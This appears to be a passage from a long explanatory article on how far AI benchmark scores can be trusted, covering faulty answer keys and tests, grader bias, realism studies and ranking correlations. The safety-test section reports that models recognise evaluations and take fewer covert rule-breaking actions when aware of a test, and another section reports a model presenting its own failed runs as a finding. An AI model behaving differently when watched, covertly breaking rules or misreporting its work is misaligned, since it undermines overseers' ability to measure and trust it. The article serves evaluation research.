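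Epoch AI also found a misstated problem in the public set, and several models had correctly answered the problem as written.

Technical failures can lower a score too. When Epoch AI tested Gemini 3 Pro on Tier 4, requests to the model kept failing on three problems. Epoch AI marked those problems as incorrect after at least ten retries. The model scored 19%, and would have scored 25% if it had solved all three.

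### Why hard tests collect broken items

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions, and the way its developers chose them probably increased the share with wrong answer keys. They rejected questions that leading models of the time could answer, which kept out easy questions. But an easy question with a wrong key could still get through, because a model that answered it correctly was marked wrong.

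Suppose that people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answer keys, and that the models can solve 80% of the other 950. The filter removes the 760 sound questions that the models can solve and keeps the other 190. If it also keeps all 50 questions with wrong keys, their share rises from 5% to 21%.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked the whole test in two stages. In the first, outside experts judged each question, its final answer and its written solution. Several models also attempted each question repeatedly, and a second group of experts weighed the results. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. In the second, two expert teams independently proposed repairs to questions that seemed fixable, and other experts settled the final wording and answer. This produced 1,143 corrected questions and left 689 uncertain.

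Some of the other 73% of HLE's questions may still have given correct scores. Some of the 1,143 had errors only in the written solution, which graders don't use. Many of the 689 are uncertain because the reviewers lacked the expertise or evidence to decide. Of the mathematics questions that did not pass the first stage, 36.8% had an answer that was definitely wrong. In engineering and the humanities, reviewers could not decide whether most of the answers were right.

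The table shows how correction changed the scores on HLE's text-only questions. The last two columns cover only the items where Zhai and colleagues changed the question or the answer.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
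| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

These figures also indicate that about a quarter of the text-only questions had a fault in the question or the answer that Zhai and colleagues could repair. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the changed questions and 9.95 points overall. If its results on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed questions must make up 9.95/38.0, or about 26%, of the total. The same calculation gives the same figure for four of the other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

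The corrected questions also seem to be easier than the rest. Grok 4.1 got 43% of them right, compared with about 24% of the others by the same calculation. This gap would be expected if wrong answer keys had let easy questions through the filter. But the comparison is imperfect because the other questions include the uncertain ones, some of which are probably still flawed.

Scores may also have risen because the repairs favoured answers that models tend to give. Models helped to identify suspicious questions and suggested some of the repairs. Experts made the final decisions, which limits this problem but doesn't rule it out. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen, but Qwen's gain was no larger than those of most other models.

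Some corrections are debatable. One question was about speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes the next piece of text and a target model accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the probabilities the two models assign to it, capped at 1. The question was what the acceptance rate would be if both were the same model. The original answer was less than 1, because the hardware performs the two calculations in slightly different ways. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, since the ratio is 1 in theory. That is the better answer to a question about the algorithm, but an engineer who has measured the acceptance rate could defend the original.

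HLE's makers have since issued a refined set of 1,000 questions called HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis includes HLE-Diamond in its current index and now lists the original HLE among its legacy tests (*Intelligence Benchmarking*). Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable because the questions differ.

### Software tests that reject correct fixes

Benchmarks such as SWE-bench grade code by running tests on it, because there is no single correct text to compare it with. The grader applies the model's change to the code as it was before the developers' fix, then runs two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second set passes both before and after the developers' fix, and checks that the model's change has not broken anything else. The change must pass every test in both sets.

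This works well if the tests check what the description asks for. But OpenAI found many that check something else, and published an example of each of the two main types.

The first example comes from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code that includes a program for drawing diagrams of how code is organised. A user complained that this program ignored type hints, which state what kind of data a variable holds. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`. This name doesn't appear in the task description, but the test file imports the function before running any tests. If a model solves the problem without adding a function of that name, the test file crashes and the model fails.

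The second example involves `nthroot_mod`, a function in SymPy, a mathematics library for Python. Given *a*, *n* and *p*, the function finds numbers *x* for which *x*<sup>*n*</sup> and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. If *a* is a multiple of *p*, then *x* = 0 is a solution, but the function left it out. For example, 17² and 0<sup>5</sup> are both divisible by 17, so 0 should be in the answer for *a* = 17², *n* = 5 and *p* = 17.

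The task description asks only for this solution to be included, but the developers had fixed three reported problems at once, and the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often made the requested fix correctly and then failed the tests for the other two problems, which the description doesn't mention.

OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. Of the audited tasks, 59.4% had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, as in the Pylint example, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description did not mention. Another 5.1% had other faults.

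The 59.4% is 82 of the 138 audited tasks, or 16.4% of all 500, though people sometimes quote it as if it applied to the whole benchmark. Few of the other 362 tasks are likely to have tests that reject all correct solutions, because o3 solved them consistently. They could still have tests that accept incorrect solutions, and auditing tasks that a model fails is a poor way to find those.

If the 82 tasks were impossible, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best published score of 80.9%. The limit isn't strict, though, because a model can sometimes guess an unstated requirement or remember it from training. All 500 tasks had already passed a 2024 review in which three experts examined each of 1,699 candidates to remove faults of this kind.

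### Scoring 80% when 30% of the tasks are broken

SWE-Bench Pro was meant to be a harder and more realistic replacement. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of these tasks and withdrew the company's recommendation to use the benchmark.

An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated these by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks and classed 249 as broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark.

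Most of the faults fell into four categories, three of which can make correct work fail. Some tests were overly strict and required details that the description did not specify. Some descriptions were underspecified, leaving out requirements that a programmer could not reasonably infer. Others were misleading and pointed the model towards behaviour that the tests rejected. The fourth category is low-coverage tests, which check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution can pass. For example, if a task is to sort names without regard to capital letters but every name in the tests is in lower case, a program that sorts capitals incorrectly would still pass.

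The engineers considered low-coverage tests the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%. Even the higher figure may be too low. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, so it could have missed weak tests, which tend to produce passes. Neither the agents nor the engineers reviewed the 445 tasks it let through. However, the engineers knew they were looking at suspicious tasks, which may have made them quicker to find fault.

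The top-scoring model must have passed some of the tasks that the audit classed as broken. It passed 587 tasks, a score of 80.3%. If every broken task were impossible, no model could score above 72.6% by the agents' count or 65.9% by the engineers'. The table shows the fewest broken tasks the top model could have passed, assuming it passed every sound task.

| | Agents' count | Engineers' count |
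|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Broken tasks the top model must have passed | at least 56 | at least 105 |
| Tasks with low-coverage tests as the fault | about 30 | about 69 |
| Passes that low-coverage tests cannot explain | at least 26 | at least 36 |

Low-coverage tests could explain many of these passes, but the model must also have passed at least 26 tasks with other faults, or 36 if the engineers are right. It may have guessed an unstated name from the conventions in the surrounding code, memorized the original solution during training, or copied it from the repository's history. Some of the tasks may also not be broken.

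If the model failed some of the sound tasks, it must have passed even more of the broken ones. The 80.3% therefore does not show what share of the tasks the model solved properly, and subtracting 30 points would not give that share either.

OpenAI attributes the faults to how the tasks were created. The developers of an open-source project write tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion. They have no reason to make the tests accept every other valid solution, or to put everything they agreed on into the original problem report. When an automated process collects the report, the fix and the tests, the tests therefore often don't match the report.

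### Passing by doing nothing

When agents change records or operate websites, the grader usually inspects the state of the system after the agent has finished. In τ-bench, an agent handles customer-service requests for businesses such as an airline, and the grader compares the final database with the correct one. Some customers ask for things that the airline's rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The correct database is then the unchanged one, so an agent that never responds also passes.

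Zhu and colleagues tested whether graders mark work correctly and found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. Their paper, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for evaluating agent benchmarks.

An agent that acts can fail the tasks in this 38% by granting the forbidden refund, so passing them is some evidence that it follows the rules. But the average score doesn't show which kinds of task an agent passed. Suppose that 38 of 100 tasks require no change because the request is forbidden. One agent completes 35 of the 62 legitimate requests and refuses 18 of the forbidden ones. Another refuses all 38 forbidden requests but completes only 15 legitimate ones. Both score 53%, although the second agent fails most of the legitimate requests.

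Before publishing the benchmark, a developer can easily find this problem by testing an agent that does nothing. It would also help to report the two groups of tasks separately and to require the agent to tell the customer why it cannot grant the request.

Graders that follow an agent's actions, rather than only inspecting the final state, can also make mistakes. The grader for τ³-Banking, a later benchmark in the same family, made errors when an agent ran into trouble and then recovered. Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted a corrected version in August, along with improvements to the grading of other tests. Scores on its index rose slightly, and the ranking stayed largely the same.

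In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that eight prominent agent benchmarks could all give high scores to an agent that had not solved the tasks.

### Judge models and long answers

Judge models also pass wrong answers and fail right ones. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) counted the errors three language models made when grading about 1,000 short answers. GPT wrongly passed 77 and wrongly failed 77. DeepSeek wrongly passed 86 and wrongly failed 73. Qianwen was stricter, wrongly passing 44 and wrongly failing 125.

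GPT wrongly passed as many answers as it wrongly failed, so its overall pass rate was correct even though about 15% of its verdicts were wrong. Combining the three models' verdicts produced 156 errors (53 wrong passes and 103 wrong failures), slightly more than GPT made alone. A panel of judges helps only when its members make different mistakes, and all three models were wrong on 89 of the answers.

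The effect of such errors on a benchmark depends on whether they fall equally on all models. If they do, they narrow the gap between models, as free passes and broken items do, but the better model usually stays ahead.

Now suppose that two models both have a true ability of 0.5, and the judge rejects 10% of the correct responses from each. One model writes long, confident responses, and the judge accepts 30% of its wrong answers, compared with 10% of the other's. The first model scores 0.60 and the second 0.50. The 10-point lead comes entirely from the judge's bias toward long, confident responses, and adding more questions would only make the lead look more certain.

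LLM judges can prefer a longer response even when the extra length adds no information. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) tested this by padding 23 responses that contained a numbered list with reworded versions of the same points. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4, the strongest judge at the time, did so in 8.7%. An auditor can test for style bias in the same way, by adding headings or a more confident tone to a response without changing its content and seeing whether the verdict changes.

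Favoring longer answers isn't always a mistake, because they may be more complete. Judges are much more reliable when they have a reference answer, as Chandak and colleagues found for mathematics problems. The problem is most serious for open-ended requests, which have no reference answer.

One remedy for a judge's bias toward longer responses is to estimate how it would have voted if the responses had been equally long. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) does this for a benchmark in which a judge compares each model's responses with those of a baseline model. Before the correction, the baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary responses ranged from 22.9% when it was told to be concise to 64.3% when it was told to be verbose. After the correction, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%.

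## Do the tasks represent the ability in real use?

A benchmark with no cues, no leaked answers and a perfect grader can still leave out much of the capability it claims to measure. An auditor can find such gaps only by comparing the whole set of tasks with the work people want the model to do.

### Where the items come from

In their review of benchmarks, Bean and colleagues treat the items in a benchmark as a sample of all the tasks its developers could have used. One of their examples is AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The exam's writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers, which are harder for language models. Easy numbers suit an exam about mathematical ideas, but they become a flaw when somebody reuses the problems to measure mathematical ability in general, because real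 figures, such as those in a company's accounts, are not chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

Convenience sampling means using whatever items are at hand. A developer who wants a more representative set can first describe the whole range of tasks, then draw from it at random or deliberately pick items to cover each part. A set that covers the whole range also helps users whose mix of tasks differs from the benchmark's. If a benchmark has 90 problems with easy numbers and 10 with awkward ones, a user who meets both equally often can average the two groups' scores. The result will be rough with only 10 awkward problems, and the user can't calculate it if the benchmark has none.

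Developers also disagree about which fields a benchmark should cover. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, in *GDPval*, took tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy, because AI's impact is so uneven. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design and quantitative trading, and they deliberately left out government and real estate. The first approach is better for estimating how much office work AI could do, and the second for assessing AI in its most valuable uses, so a score on one benchmark can't replace a score on the other.

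Tasks also differ in how closely they resemble real work. Exam questions are one step removed from it. Constructed tasks, such as reading a made-up conversation and working out what each speaker believes, are invented for the test. Some benchmarks put real requests in an artificial setting, such as by having a model carry out people's shopping requests on a mock website. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used complete real tasks, such as writing a database query that somebody needs.

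Realistic tasks can still cover only a small part of the ability being tested. SWE-bench Verified consists of bugs from real software, but Epoch AI points out that most are simple ones from a small set of well-known projects. A model could fix all of them without designing a program.

### Medical advice to the public

Language models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. Whether they can help a worried person at home is a different question, which Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested in a randomised study published in February 2026. (Bean also led the review of benchmarks.)

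Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to act as the patient, choose what to do and name the conditions they had considered. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

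When the models received the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming a relevant condition.

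Correct answers were lost both during the conversations and afterwards. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they worked alone, a drop of roughly 26 percentage points. When they failed to name one, the user had often left out important symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. At least another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were correct, while 39% of the conditions participants listed in their final answers were correct. Participants were therefore hardly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

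The models also caused some of the trouble. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They gathered exam questions on the same topics and compared each model's score with how well its users did in the matching scenario. The exam score was higher in 26 of 30 comparisons and largely uncorrelated with the users' results. In another test, they replaced the participants with language models that played the patient. These simulated patients got better results than real people, varied less, and only weakly predicted real people's results.

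The exam questions may well be a good measure of medical knowledge, but they do not test whether a model can get the relevant facts from a person who does not know which facts matter, or give advice that the person can act on. Bean and colleagues also cite a study in which doctors using a model did only slightly better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone, so inexperience with medicine is not the whole explanation.

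All three models are now several generations old, and the participants were only pretending to be ill. A current model may ask better questions, but its exam score would not show whether it does.

### Would the maintainers accept the code?

The maintainers of an open-source project read each proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the software. SWE-bench Verified replaces their judgement with software tests. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked how much difference this makes.

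METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects to review 296 AI-written changes. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the main analysis, the maintainers reviewed only changes that had passed the tests, and METR counted the others as rejected. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

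Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. A model whose changes they accepted on 34% of tasks gets an adjusted rate of 50%, meaning its changes were accepted half as often as the human-written ones.

Even after this adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, and about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The adjusted figure is fairer if the maintainers judged AI code about as strictly as human code of the same quality. But they might have recognised some of the old human changes, which would make the human baseline too high and the models look worse.

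The maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes point to different flaws in the benchmark. Some changes did not fix the problem or broke other parts of the software, which are grading errors because the tests should have caught them. Other changes worked but were too wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The tests correctly passed these for working, but the benchmark did not measure the ability to write code that other people can maintain. Claude 4 Opus produced hardly any more acceptable changes than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were only about code quality.

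METR does not call this a limit on what models can do. Human programmers usually get comments from a maintainer and revise their work, while the models had one attempt. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. On the other hand, the maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally ask for. The results also include no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the jobs were small. The human changes averaged about 17 lines, compared with more than 500 in an earlier METR comparison.

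### Paid projects and office work

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI agents on 240 paid freelance projects in 23 fields. They counted how often an agent's result was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects (six) and GPT-5 on 1.7% (four). A difference of two projects means little, but both agents were clearly very far from replacing freelancers.

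Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, or about 99 of the 240 projects. It reported about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The earlier 2.5% was therefore poor evidence that AI would long remain unable to do real work.

The 41.3% still does not mean that AI can do 41% of remote work. A client writes a freelance brief for a stranger, so the brief has to contain most of what the freelancer needs to know. Employees rely much more on things nobody has written down. Epoch AI gives the example of answering an email about a possible job, which takes a person minutes. A model cannot answer it without knowing whether the recipient wants the job and when they are free to talk.

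Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results against the standards they would apply to an employee. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average, but none of the work was good enough to use without corrections.

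The missing 35% included some of the most important requirements. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and gave them so little room to respond that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a major finding about the models' abilities. That report would have left a manager worse off than no report, even if its charts and prose had met every other requirement.

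*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including the two that led Epoch AI's index of general capability, and found that none met the standard for employees.

This does not necessarily conflict with the 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, because the two tests use different tasks and scales. One counts finished projects, and the other reports the share of requirements met. These scores can differ widely even on the same work. If a job has 20 requirements and a model has an independent 95% chance of meeting each one, it meets all of them only 36% of the time.

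Epoch AI's test also understates how well models do Epoch AI's work as a whole. A test that drops a task once models can do it will always show models failing at the tasks that remain. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task from Epoch AI's test after Fable 5.1 began to produce an acceptable chart most of the time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

### Getting it right every time

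Most benchmarks report how often a model is right on a single try, but someone who wants to run a process unsupervised needs to know whether the model will be right every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this at Google in *Humanity's First Exam*, using 544 questions that people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

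The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change the names, the order or the picture. The researchers ran every model six times on each question. If *c* of the six answers are right, the probability that four of them, drawn at random, are all right is

*c*(*c* − 1)(*c* − 2)(*c* − 3) / 360

If four of the six answers to a question are drawn at random, the probability that all four are right is 1 when all six are right, 1/3 when five are, and 1/15 when four are. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a family gives the probability that all 16 answers are right. The table shows the five models that did best on this measure, with Claude Opus 5.5 for comparison.

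| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in four tries | Right on all four tries | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
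| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The top five models average 97% on a single try and 86% when all 16 answers have to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 is less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on the first measure and 29 points behind on the second. Some of that gap is due to refusals, which count as failures and lower its score by 4.4 points.

Models inevitably score lower when they must answer a question correctly on all 16 tries instead of one, but their scores remain surprisingly high. If a model that is right 97% of the time made its mistakes at random, it would get all 16 tries right only about 61% of the time. The best models do much better because their mistakes are concentrated in a few questions.

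"Reliability" is a slightly misleading name for what the test measures, because consistent errors also lower the score. GPT-6.2 Astra is right at least once in four tries on 97.9% of questions and right all four times on 97.5%. Its answers rarely vary between right and wrong, but it gets about 2% of the questions wrong every time, and repeating them would not help. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions that a model never answered correctly in six tries, and the other half comes from answers that varied.

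Kelly and colleagues conclude that top models rarely fail for lack of the underlying capability, since they give at least one right answer in nearly every family of four questions. But a model gets 16 tries at each family, and its one right answer can be to the easiest question. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, probably because it was harder than the other three, which caused few failures.

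The test also overstates how often models fail at simple things. The researchers kept a question only if at least one model from a test panel got it wrong, so the failure rate on ordinary easy questions should be lower. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, an error that matters little to people who work only with text.

People also make mistakes. Individual participants answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final set correctly, a lower rate than the best models achieved. If their mistakes were random, a person would get 16 in a row right about 21% of the time. Nobody tested this, and people who check their work would probably do better, but the results do not show that humans have the consistency the models lack.

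How much the missing consistency matters depends on the use. A person who asks one question and can see the picture will notice most mistakes, but a program that reads thousands of delivery notes overnight needs the kind of result shown in the last column.

### Does behaviour in a safety test carry over?

Safety tests often measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. A tester might leave a password where an agent can find it and see whether the agent uses it without permission. The result is useful only if the model behaves the same way outside the test, and a model that detects the test may behave differently.

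Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it classifies as real use and 0.5% of those it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies 80% of tests, the tester will observe misbehaviour in 1.4% of runs (0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 5%). The rate in real use would be 5% if the model never classified real use as a test. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 1.4% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 5%.

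Models could already recognise many tests in 2025. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts of tests and real use and asked how likely each was to be a test. The probability that Gemini 2.5 Pro rated a randomly chosen test higher than a randomly chosen real conversation was 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.92 for the human comparison group. Models have improved a great deal since then, so 0.83 is probably too low for current ones.

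Recognising a safety test distorts the result only if it changes what the model does. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, found evidence that it does. Models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when their reasoning showed awareness of a test than when it did not.

Tests can also overstate a model's harmful behaviour, because a model that treats a scenario as fictional may do something in it that it would refuse to do to a real company. Testers can reduce both errors by building tests from records of real use and by checking whether behaviour changes when they make a scenario more realistic. If a model doesn't mention that it suspects a test, that is only weak evidence that it doesn't suspect one.

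### The case for narrow tests

Realistic tests are expensive, and their results are often less precise than those of simple tests. METR needed experienced maintainers to read hundreds of changes, and covered 95 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks. The Remote Labor Index has 240 projects, so Claude Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish it from a model scoring 21%, but not from one scoring 38%. Simple tests can use an exact-match grader, which marks thousands of short answers in seconds and gives the same marks every time.

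Real work is also harder to grade fairly. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had accepted. Automating the judgement reintroduces the faults that OpenAI found in software tests. Developers of narrow benchmarks avoid much of this problem by choosing questions with one short answer, but that choice also excludes much of the work people do in practice.

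A narrow test can predict performance it does not directly measure. In METR's study, both benchmark scores and maintainers' acceptance rates tended to rise with newer models, although acceptance may have risen more slowly. METR therefore treats benchmark scores as useful evidence for comparing models.

The medical study shows that such predictions can fail, probably because success depended on steps the exam did not include. Scores on Humanity's First Exam don't reliably predict success on paid projects either. Claude Fable 5.2 gets all 16 answers right in 74% of families, compared with 83% for GPT-6 Astra, yet Claude Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many projects on the Remote Labor Index.

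One compromise is to run an expensive study occasionally and use it to interpret the results of a cheap test. If maintainers accept half of the changes that pass the tests, a company could expect a model that passes the tests on 80% of tasks to produce acceptable work on about 40% of similar tasks. But that ratio depends on the model. GPT-5's code was substantially worse than the code from the Anthropic models METR tested, so a ratio measured on those models would have overestimated how much of GPT-5's work the maintainers would accept.

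## Does the score measure the named capability or general ability?

A language model that scores higher than others on reasoning benchmarks usually scores higher on general knowledge and reading comprehension too. Its reasoning score may therefore mostly reflect its general ability, not reasoning in particular. To find out, researchers have to compare the same models' scores on many benchmarks.

### How related tests should agree

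Spearman correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if the order is identical, −1 if it is reversed and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. For *n* models without ties, it equals

1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one benchmark and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on another. Four of them move by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

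In 1959, the psychologists Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several traits with several methods each and comparing all the correlations. The table applies their idea to four invented benchmarks that cover two subjects in two formats.

| | Algebra, written answers | History, multiple choice | History, written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, multiple choice | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Algebra, written answers | | 0.25 | 0.35 |
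| History, multiple choice | | | 0.80 |

The two algebra benchmarks agree closely despite their different formats, and so do the two history benchmarks, which psychologists call convergent validity. The algebra benchmarks agree much less with the history benchmarks, which is called discriminant validity. If all six correlations between the four benchmarks were about 0.80, there would be convergent validity but no discriminant validity, and so no evidence of an algebra ability separate from whatever produces good history scores. If the high correlations were instead between benchmarks with the same format, the scores would mostly reflect skill at that format.

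Rankings use only each model's total score. Item response theory, a family of statistical methods from educational testing, uses the result on every item. In its simplest version, each model has an ability θ and each item a difficulty *b*, and the probability of a right answer is

1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − *b*)</sup>)

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty succeeds half the time. A model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a model two units above succeeds 88% of the time. Other versions add a discrimination value for each item, which sets how sharply the success rate rises with ability.

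To test whether two benchmarks measure the same ability, researchers can fit this formula once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark, then compare how well the two versions predict held-out results. If using separate abilities barely improves the predictions, the results give little reason to treat the benchmarks as measuring different things.

These methods come from human exams, and Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that data from AI benchmarks often looks quite different. A human test may have thousands of takers, while a study of language models usually has far more items than models. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) show in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* how unstable the estimates can be. They split their models randomly into two halves and picked the 25 items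 that discriminated best in one half. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, those items kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other half. Adding statistical constraints raised this to 68%.

### Reasoning and knowledge

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made the comparison by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They labelled each benchmark with a concept, using its developers' description where possible. Seventeen benchmarks tested reasoning, knowledge, comprehension or summarisation. The other 39 tested safety, under seven labels such as refusal, bias and privacy.

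The main analysis excluded eight benchmarks. On four, the best model beat the median model by less than 5% of the scoring range. On the other four, rankings depended on whether models formatted their answers as the grader expected. In one of these, bAbI, the instructions were to reply with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 items required a two-step route such as "west north", and 47 models failed all 52.

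On the remaining 48 benchmarks, leaving out summarisation, two tests of the same capability ranked models about as similarly, on average, as two tests of different capabilities. Summarisation did stand apart. Reasoning tests therefore agreed with each other, as did knowledge tests, but both agreed about as closely with tests of other capabilities.

Results on single items, available for 37 benchmarks, supported the same conclusion. Desai and colleagues measured how often the fitted formula gave a correct response a higher probability than an incorrect one. Allowing separate abilities improved this figure by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks, 0.002 for pairs of knowledge benchmarks and 0.011 for mixed pairs. Separate abilities therefore helped no more when a reasoning benchmark was paired with a knowledge benchmark than when it was paired with another reasoning benchmark.

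Safety benchmarks with the same label agreed much less than capability benchmarks did, with an average correlation 0.29 lower. Pairs of refusal, safety detection or bias benchmarks often had correlations near or below zero, so a company could look good or bad on "bias" depending on which test it chose.

These results also hold for newer models. When Desai and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for models released before and after October 2024, the gap between capability and safety benchmarks was larger among the newer ones.

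### Does format matter more than subject?

For reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, Desai and colleagues also tested whether a shared concept or a shared scoring format better predicted how strongly two benchmarks correlated. When they separated formats into multiple choice, free answers graded by exact match and free answers graded by a judge model, shared format had a regression weight of 0.275 and shared concept 0.138. When they separated only judge-graded answers from everything else, the weights were 0.526 and −0.058.

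The second pair of figures is weaker evidence than it looks. Every benchmark in the analysis that used a judge tested refusal, and only one refusal benchmark, the multiple-choice part of SG-Bench, did not use a judge. The regression therefore had very little data for separating the effect of using a judge from the effect of testing refusal. Reasoning and comprehension benchmarks were also classified as sharing a format but not a concept, so if general ability makes their scores correlate, the correlation is counted as an effect of format.

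Two benchmarks can rank models similarly and still draw on different abilities. SG-Bench's multiple-choice part ranked models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like other refusal benchmarks. It correlated at about 0.5 with two reasoning benchmarks, one of them from a law school admission test. But assuming separate abilities predicted its results on individual items clearly better than assuming an ability shared with either reasoning benchmark.

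Bias benchmarks offer a cleaner comparison because several of them test both gender and race. Gender and race scores from the same benchmark had an average correlation 0.72 higher than scores for the same type of bias from different benchmarks. We would expect the opposite if the benchmarks measured gender bias and racial bias as such. The results depended far more on how a developer wrote and scored the questions than on whether they were about gender or race.

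### Safety scores that rise with capability

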